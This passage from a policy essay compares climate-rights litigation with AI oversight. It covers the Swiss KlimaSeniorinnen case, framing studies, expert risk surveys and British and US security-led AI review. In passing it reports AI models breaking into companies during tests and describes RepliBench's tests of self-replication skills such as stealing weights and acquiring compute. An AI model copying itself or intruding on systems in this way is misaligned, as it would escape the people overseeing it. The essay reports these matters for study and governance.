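The court allowed the association to bring the case and found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It left open whether the right to life also applied. It also found that the Swiss courts had denied the association a proper hearing.

The judges required only that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that Swiss emissions had caused a particular heatwave. As in *Urgenda*, a state could not excuse itself by pointing to the emissions of others. The court gave states little freedom over whether to set adequate targets but wide freedom over how to meet them.

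Switzerland had promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, but its cuts averaged about 11% between 2013 and 2020. Voters rejected a new law in June 2021, and at the time of the judgment the country had no legal targets for 2025 to 2030. The referendum was no defence, because the law had a gap regardless of the cause. That will worry anyone who fears that rights take decisions away from voters, although the court left Switzerland free to choose measures its voters would accept.

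The government had also never calculated a national carbon budget. The association estimated that Switzerland's equal per-person share of the global budget, for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, was 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. Even with planned cuts, the country would use that up by around 2034. The court did not adopt the estimate, but it doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them in some way.

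The judgment also requires states to publish the information behind their climate rules, give people access to studies that let them assess their own risk, and take the public's views into account.

### Whether the rulings changed conduct

The Swiss government resisted the judgment. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that in August 2024 the government criticised the court's reasoning, said it already met the requirements on climate policy and rejected wider rights for associations to sue. The lower house of parliament had accused the court of judicial activism. Switzerland did pay the €80,000 in legal costs on time, and it brought new climate laws into force in January 2025. It presented one of them, a law on emissions, as a response to the judgment, although parliament had passed it weeks before the ruling.

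The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises how states carry out the court's judgments. Switzerland wanted the committee to close the case at its first review in March 2025, according to Swissinfo. The committee later invited the Swiss government to consider an independent climate council, which the government refused to create on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) treats this refusal as part of a pattern of resistance.

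On 4 December 2026 the committee again declined to close the case and set the next review for December 2027 at the latest, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026). Ziegler's *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (2026) quotes the committee as seeing "certain risks" that Switzerland will miss its 2030 targets. Anliker's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), a statement by the association and Greenpeace, calls the decision a clear finding of non-compliance. Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026) is milder, reporting that the committee welcomed an outside review of climate policy that the government had commissioned.

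The Dutch and German governments changed their climate policies after their own courts set deadlines. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg let Switzerland choose its own remedy, and Switzerland changed its policy much less. The type of order may not explain the difference, because public support for climate policy also varied across the three countries. Still, a national law that lets courts set deadlines for AI regulators looks more promising than a general duty that only the Strasbourg court can enforce.

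### The advisory opinions of 2025

Two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change in July 2025. Such opinions carry authority but do not bind states as a judgment does.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, answering questions from Chile and Colombia, recognised a right to a healthy climate and held that states must regulate and supervise companies whose emissions endanger it. A narrow majority also held that a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that no treaty can override, forbids conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. The court derived this rule from environmental dangers, though its reasoning about irreversibility might appeal to someone who wants to prevent extinction from any cause.

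At the urging of the Pacific state of Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have on climate change. The judges unanimously concluded that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. A government can breach that duty by failing to regulate private companies, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. A state that breaks its obligations may have to pay compensation, but only if the claimant shows a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage.

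The opinion helps Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument for a duty to regulate extinction risk, which depends on precaution binding states beyond a few treaties. The duty to prevent environmental harm also binds China and the United States. But an AI-assisted pandemic or a model that escapes human control is not obviously environmental harm, so a lawyer would have to show that the same duty covers other cross-border dangers. The court may also be unable to hear the case, because neither China nor the United States accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction.

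### Climate change at the Security Council

Britain organised the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007, arguing that droughts, floods and shortages could lead to war. More than 50 countries took part. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, compared the danger to that of guns and bombs. China answered that the Council lacked the expertise to deal with climate change and was the wrong place to decide on it. Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on the role of bodies in which all countries take part. The Council adopted no resolution or statement.

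Later Council texts were cautious. In a 2011 statement, the Council accepted that climate change might aggravate existing threats to peace in the long run, and in a 2017 resolution it recognised the effects of climate change on stability around Lake Chad. Ireland and Niger then drafted the first general resolution on climate and security. It would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years.

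On 13 December 2021, 12 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a draft resolution on climate change. India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's veto defeated the resolution, which 113 countries had sponsored. India said the draft would move the issue away from the UN climate talks, where every country has a say, and draw attention from rich countries' failure to provide the money they had promised. Russia said it would politicise a scientific and economic question. Both objections resemble the warnings of securitization theorists, but Russia also had its own reasons to resist climate action because it earns much of its income from oil and gas.

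The draft gave nobody emergency powers, so its defeat is little evidence of whether securitization leads to abuse. It shows that even a modest security claim can provoke governments that distrust the institution behind it.

Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann compared what such claims achieved within countries in *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016). They sorted the claims by what people wanted to protect (a state's territory, individuals or the planet) and by whether they described a direct danger or a more diffuse risk. The four countries they studied went different ways:

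| Country | How advocates used security language | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly as a threat to the nation, with think tanks and retired officers prominent | Defence and intelligence agencies began planning for climate change, but a national emissions law failed in the Senate |
| Germany | Mainly as a risk to people in poorer countries and to the planet | More support for emission cuts, aid and climate diplomacy |
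| Mexico | Mainly as a risk to people and the planet, with much encouragement from abroad | Support for an ambitious climate law, passed in 2012 |
| Turkey | Rarely, and with little success | Officials went on treating climate change largely as an economic matter |

Advocates' choice of what to protect seems to have mattered more than their use of the word "security". In the United States, framing climate change as a national security threat gave the military and intelligence agencies a larger role but did not produce a law to cut emissions. In Germany and Mexico, the language was closer to a rights-based frame and supported civilian policy. However, Germany had a strong environmental movement long before anyone called climate change a security issue, so politics may explain both the language and the results. None of the four countries adopted the emergency measures that the original theory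 describes.

The American gains were also fragile. In 2025 a new administration told the Pentagon to abandon much of its climate work. If legislators place AI oversight inside a defence agency, a single change of leadership could end it in the same way.

### Which of the courts' supports AI has

The courts could rely on the IPCC because governments had already accepted its work. Government delegates approve its main summaries line by line, and in the Swiss case neither Switzerland nor the other governments that took part disputed its findings. That made it easy to show that the state knew about the danger. The judges also accepted findings that were less than certain, such as the finding that climate change increases deaths from heat, which the IPCC held with only "medium confidence".

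The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest counterpart. It draws on more than 100 experts, and governments nominate advisers to it, but its writers control the text and no government has to approve their conclusions. A state can therefore receive the report without accepting its findings. The evidence is firmer on biological misuse than on loss of control, where the inconclusive findings could support an order to investigate, but hardly a particular limit on development.

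In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over the objection of the United States. The panel must summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. It could in time become a source of evidence for courts, like the IPCC, but it lacks the IPCC's decades of assessments, and its mandate excludes military AI, which other AI rules also tend to exempt.

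No measure of AI risk works as well as emissions do for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about equally wherever it comes from, so a court can compare a country's total with a target. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, as California and the EU do, but better training methods can make a smaller model more dangerous than a larger one. Governments have also not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 1.5°C limit. A court could still ask for figures on procedure, such as how many frontier models independent evaluators tested before release, or how quickly companies reported serious incidents. It could use those figures to judge whether a state was enforcing its rules, but not whether the rules were strict enough.

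Climate harm was also well under way when the judges ruled. The Strasbourg court cited studies that attributed tens of thousands of early deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. Claude models broke into real companies in 2026, so a claimant could point to actual intrusions, but neither loss of control nor people using AI to make weapons has caused a comparable death toll. A court that waited for such a death toll would act too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

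AI should be easier for courts than climate change in one respect. The Strasbourg judges departed from their older case law partly because emissions come from homes, farms, factories and roads, so a government cannot reduce them just by regulating a few dangerous sites. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a court could more easily apply the older case law on dangerous sites to their laboratories.

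The climate reasoning is harder to apply to countries without a leading AI developer. Each tonne of greenhouse gas that Switzerland avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, whatever other countries do, but one reckless company abroad could cause an AI catastrophe even if every other company were careful. Regulating a single developer may still lower the overall chance of disaster, and the court's "real prospect" test does not require certainty. A state with no developer at all would have to show what it could do about DNA suppliers, data centres or the models on sale in its market.

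The Security Council is an even less promising way around this problem. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, both hold vetoes, and in 2021 a single veto stopped a climate resolution that mainly asked for better planning and a report.

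## Studies of how AI risk is framed and how people respond

The climate research compared what security language achieved in four countries. For AI, researchers have instead counted words in policy documents and tested messages on members of the public. These methods measure what officials write and what people believe, but they don't directly measure what legislators do.

### What officials write about AI

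Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientists and AI experts, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared. The clearest contrast was between two official documents:

| Share of all codings in the document | President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | National Security Commission on AI, interim report, 2019 |
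|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission presented AI as a threat, while the executive order presented it as a risk to manage. They think each body's job largely explains the difference. Political party might also explain it, since most of the threat language came from the first Trump administration and most of the risk language from Biden's, but they had too few documents to tell.

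Scientists mostly spoke for humanity as a whole. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called on governments to cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was an exception among the experts. His 2024 essay presented the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China.

Twenty-five texts are too few to represent American policy, and the two official documents differ in date, author and purpose as well as in language. The codes also reflect a document's subject as much as its attitude. A 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators on AI and national security scored 43.7% for militarization, four times the commission's score, but any briefing on that subject has to discuss the military. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report testing whether a second person would apply the codes the same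 way.

Their preference for risk management over threat language therefore rests more on theory and history than on the counts. They admit that risk management has drawbacks too, since it can encourage people to police themselves. They also argue that national security measures can serve global safety, because governments that want to keep their monopoly on force share a reason to stop AI from helping terrorists. Each government can start at home before negotiating a treaty.

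Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. Their program moved a window of about 15 words through each text and linked terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict. They then looked for the terms with the most links, the terms connected to other well-connected terms, and the closest neighbours of "safety":

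| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms at the core of enforcement | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (which check products) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | Health | Robustness | Stability |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU regulates AI as a product that someone must certify, the United States as a technical system that should work reliably, and China as a service that could disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct international coordination even if every government sincerely wanted to coordinate.

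The main evidence that American officials understand safety as robustness seems to be a single use of the word "robustness". A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" fell into exactly 15 in the American texts. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" appears 83 times.

"Right" scored higher for connectedness in the American texts (0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the European ones (0.306), even though Europe has the more rights-based law. The program counted "fundamental rights" separately, which may have lowered the European score. Guo and Zhang name few of their American documents, so readers cannot rule out that a single text about rights raised the American score.

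Different vocabularies may also matter less than Guo and Zhang suggest. Two governments that don't agree on what "safety" means could still agree to warn each other about any model that gave expert help with a pathogen. The International Health Regulations already require countries with very different political systems to warn of outbreaks quickly.

### Two arguments that security language backfires

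In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that talk of a race with China is now used to fight regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rival. His examples include Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and similar appeals by OpenAI and Google to the White House.

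According to Abiri, the idea makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. A technological lead lasts long enough to be worth the sacrifice.
2. Regulation slows innovation considerably.
3. Moving faster makes the country safer overall.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, though he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. On the third, he expects deregulation to spread hacking tools and knowledge about biological weapons, and eventually to push countries into deploying systems they cannot control.

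The best reply to the first point is that even a short lead could be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief in American policy circles that very powerful AI would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. If that belief is right, the speed at which rivals caught up in the past is a poor guide, because a lead of a few months could matter. But a sudden jump in capability would also leave less time to notice that a system was escaping control, so it would make oversight more valuable as well as speed.

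Describing AI as a race with China has not always prevented regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing to China, but the ban never became law. California and New York later passed frontier AI laws. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that American states lead in regulating AI while the federal government takes a limited role. Fear of China has also led to some controls, such as Washington's restrictions on chip exports to slow Chinese progress. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that race language discourages federal rules for American developers.

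Abiri argues that AI's dangers to national security call for stronger regulation. He criticizes the fear of falling behind a rival, and someone could accept his whole argument and still want a security agency to test whether models can help with weapons.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using the supposed arms race and "speculative" existential risks to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision they say belongs to the public. They are most concerned about military uses of AI.

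Khlaaf and Myers West's model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers still use explicit limits like this. For example, safety equipment that meets the highest standard Khlaaf and Myers West cite may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

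One paper argues that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have proposed safety cases for the claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying what probability of one would be acceptable. A military buyer who sees the term "safety case" may assume that the system has met the engineering standard.

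A defender of the AI companies could answer that the old methods need a known use and a measurable failure rate, and that a general-purpose model has neither. Testing what a model can do is a reasonable start when there is no record of past catastrophes. Loss of control was also easier to dismiss as speculative in April 2025, when Khlaaf and Myers West published, than after Claude models broke into real companies during tests.

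Their argument also conflates two groups with different aims. People who talk about a race usually want faster adoption, while many who warn of extinction want international limits, as the scientists' statements show. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a similar causal claim, that talk of extinction increased hype and investment and so distracted people from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then increased concern about extinction.

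But these replies do not answer the central complaint. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and California's SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety plans. Legislators in both places have decided what counts as a catastrophe or a systemic risk, but not how probable one may be before a company has to stop.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

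A common objection to focusing on catastrophic risk is that it draws attention away from harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

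Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

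The table shows the estimated effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value, which is corrected for the number of tests, is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
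| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 10-point scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 on a 10-point scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
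| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

The only sign that participants were distracted from immediate harm was a drop in how serious they rated it in the second experiment. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, though they rated the two about equally serious.

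These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. However, five headlines are a weak stand-in for years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a regulator with 20 inspectors has to choose what to inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly notes that the experiments do not show whether warnings about extinction affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

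### Security, race and rights messages

The best-known test of a security frame comes from climate research. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers, Nisbet and colleagues gave each of 1,127 Americans one news article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. The health article was the most likely to produce emotions that favour action, such as hope. The security article seemed to anger some people who already doubted climate change, the group advocates had hoped it would persuade. The experiment measured emotions more than support for particular laws, and AI does not yet divide Americans as climate change did in 2010.

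In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early test on AI, the research group GovAI asked Americans to read one of three messages about competition with China. Urging the United States to stay ahead changed little, as did appealing to common humanity. Warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. Many people saw no conflict between racing and cooperating, since 29% of those who wanted cooperation with China also wanted more military investment.

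*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* describes an experiment that came closer to testing whether people put competition ahead of a right. It found that reminding Chinese internet users of the contest with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions, made them more willing to give personal data to private companies. The researchers think nationalism was the likely reason. The result suggests that framing AI as a race can weaken people's attachment to their own privacy, but the researchers did not ask participants what the law should allow.

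Cheng (2026) found that messages about a technological threat to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system, but did not measure their views on regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which telling people that AI was good for the environment lowered their support for regulation. A short message can therefore change support for AI rules, though this one concerned neither security nor rights.

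Polls that mention China have mixed results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The conservative pollster America's New Majority Project found that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, still a minority, after people considered that China might lead the world in AI. It asked the same people before and after, with no control group, so the rise may partly reflect their guesses about what the pollster wanted to hear.

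People who worry about China may still accept outside scrutiny of AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 72% rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance and 78% rated monitoring of the most capable systems at least 6. Of those who chose a type of organisation to run such systems, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were somewhat more likely to choose the US government or private firms. But these are correlations, and respondents said whom they would trust to "manage and operate" advanced AI, not who should check the operator.

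The same preference for cooperation appeared in a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people chose between sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Securitization theory would predict the opposite, at least if the public saw military AI mainly as a contest between nations.

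Party may affect how people respond to the framing of AI as a race between countries more than it affects their views on regulation in general. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. In message tests by the consultancy Engagious (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026), some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so the worry that makes national rules unpopular may make a treaty more attractive.

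None of these experiments tests a rights frame directly. Researchers could give one group an argument that AI rules protect people's rights, another an argument that they protect national security, and a third no argument, and then compare support for the same law. It would be even more useful to ask whether each group would accept secret test results or demand an independent inspector. Until someone runs such an experiment, we can only guess whether rights language or security language wins more public support for AI oversight.

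*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Advocates may therefore find that neither a catastrophic-risk frame nor a rights frame works best. A campaigner could describe either risk in terms of rights, such as a child's right to protection, but the test doesn't show that the word "rights" would make the message more effective.

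### How specialists rank the risks

The public's priorities might differ from those of people who study AI risk professionally. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their answers.

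The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to democracy or privacy. They considered one future without new AI safeguards and another with practical, cost-effective ones:

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
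|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

These five risks also had the highest average severity scores, but the scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their exact order means little. The first category combines misuse with loss of control, so the results don't show which of the two the experts feared more. The figure for a separate category, AI systems that pursue unintended goals, was about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them.

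Security risks and rights risks overlap in the list. It includes concentration of power and false information alongside weapons, and severe damage to civil rights or democratic norms counted as a catastrophe in itself on the severity scale. The specialists also worried about competition, which framing AI as a race might increase.

The survey's probabilities are much less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Many experts work in this field because they worry about AI, and the survey let people nominate themselves. Each expert estimated only risks within their own expertise, where they may be especially concerned, and 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a far larger catastrophe of 800 million deaths. Losing $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than losing a million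 lives.

Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That depends on whether the framework limits the risk to each individual or to society as a whole. Suppose AI had a 10% chance of killing a million people at random within five years. The expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year, or about 2.5 per million people worldwide. Starr's upper limit for nuclear power was 100 per million, so an individual limit of that size would allow the risk, while a limit on the probability of very large disasters would not.

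Khlaaf and Myers West associate a heavy emphasis on societal risk with autocracy, though they accept that democracies measure both societal and individual risk. Catastrophes whose victims could be anyone complicate their argument, because the societal measure captures most of the danger. Each person's own risk may be small, much as the ex ante view in contractualism gives each person only a weak complaint against a random attack. Legislators who want a democratic threshold for AI would need to set one for the size of a disaster as well as for the danger to each person.

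The experts mostly held developers and governments responsible for dealing with the risks, and thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable. If they are right, users and the public have the most reason to demand oversight but the least power to carry it out.

### From opinion to law

Public opinion has not reliably shaped American AI policy. In March 2025, a Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters found that a majority supported stricter AI rules even if they somewhat reduced competitiveness. Two months later, the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure did not become law, but the vote shows that legislators could depart far from what most respondents wanted.

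One explanation is that, for chip controls, the race argument mainly had to persuade a small group of officials rather than the electorate. Transformer traces the argument's influence to advisers and officials in the Biden administration, who grew concerned about a race to very powerful AI after the release of ChatGPT. An experiment on ordinary voters might therefore find no effect from a message that had already persuaded the people who wrote the policy.

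The distraction argument has a similar gap. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction stayed worried about immediate harms. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, however, dropped discrimination from the compulsory list of risks and kept loss of control. Nothing shows that extinction warnings influenced the drafters, but institutions can give a harm less attention even when the public is just as worried about it.

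To find out whether a frame changes law, researchers would have to follow drafts, budgets, staff and published reports over time, and compare bodies that adopted security language with similar ones that did not. Word counts could help date the change in language. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the frame from the effects of a change of government or new evidence of danger, since either could alter both the language and the law.

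## Security-led oversight of AI in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each renamed their public body for testing AI models in 2025, and in 2026 the White House gave an intelligence agency a central role in reviewing new models. These changes allow only a rough comparison of what officials did before and after, because both countries had recently changed governments and AI models became much better at hacking over the same period.

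### Britain renames its institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

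Kyle (2025) explained the name change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He thought it also matched what the public expected of such a body. The letter said that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without dealing with its risks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would draw on the expertise of defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

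The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle pointed to two other programmes in the same department, a competition that supports new remedies for discrimination and a project on responsible adoption of AI. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the new name described what the institute's priorities had always been. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's plans, or with The Independent's report that the institute was still studying AI's wider effects on society when Kyle renamed it.

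Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. Kyle's two programmes partly address this concern. But a competition for new remedies does not give anyone the pre-release access to leading models that the AI Security Institute often has. Britain therefore lost the chance to have the same experts test the most capable models for bias as well as for whether they could help with weapons.

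Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine military uses of AI, but feared that superficial tests would clear models for defence work before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, whereas Kyle had presented the British institute's partnerships with leading AI companies as a strength. The renaming did not resolve this, because it gave the institute no legal power to demand a model from a company that refused to cooperate.

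Securitization theory predicts that misuse will gain attention before loss of control, and the only new team Kyle announced was to work on crime. But Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute went on to do substantial work on that problem. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing its own weights and keeping the copies running. The best models could already do many of the individual tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Anthropic was among the fund's backers, so Khlaaf's concern about independence applies here too.

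In 2026 the institute also reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Britain's experience therefore suggests that a security frame can cover loss of control and allow an institution to publish, but it supports the worry that such a frame will displace ordinary rights concerns.

### The United States drops "safety"

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renaming had more to do with distrust of regulation than with fear of AI, though the centre was still responsible for testing whether models could help with hacking and weapons.

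Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces officials' fear of AI to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. A new capability seems to have changed how officials talked about AI, which makes it harder to argue that their language caused everything that followed.

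Ferren and Nguyen discuss the resulting policy in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. According to Ferren, President Trump nearly issued a version in May that would have given officials 90 days to examine a model, but withdrew it over concerns that so long a review would hurt American companies competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June kept the review but shortened it to 30 days.

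### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order concerns what AI models can do to computer systems. Its text in the Federal Register sets out a process that officials had 60 days to design:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development reaches the threshold.
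3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

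Developers take part voluntarily. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public. Officials can therefore see a model earlier than they would in a check just before its public launch.

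The order leaves most of the important terms undefined, including what score makes a model "covered" and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service notes that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. That worry is realistic, since the NSA lost the hacking tool behind WannaCry.

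However, the order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies look for software flaws and distribute the fixes. If the clearinghouse works, it could reduce the harm from keeping flaws secret. But Ferren expects consistent patching to remain difficult, especially for small utilities and schools, and notes that the federal government has substantially cut its cybersecurity workforce.

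### A voluntary review or a licence?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In early July officials reportedly approved a broad release.

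The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that developers call their cooperation voluntary only because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that one president can decide in secret who gets a model and when. An administration could, for instance, give its own party early access before an election or delay a model from a company it disliked.

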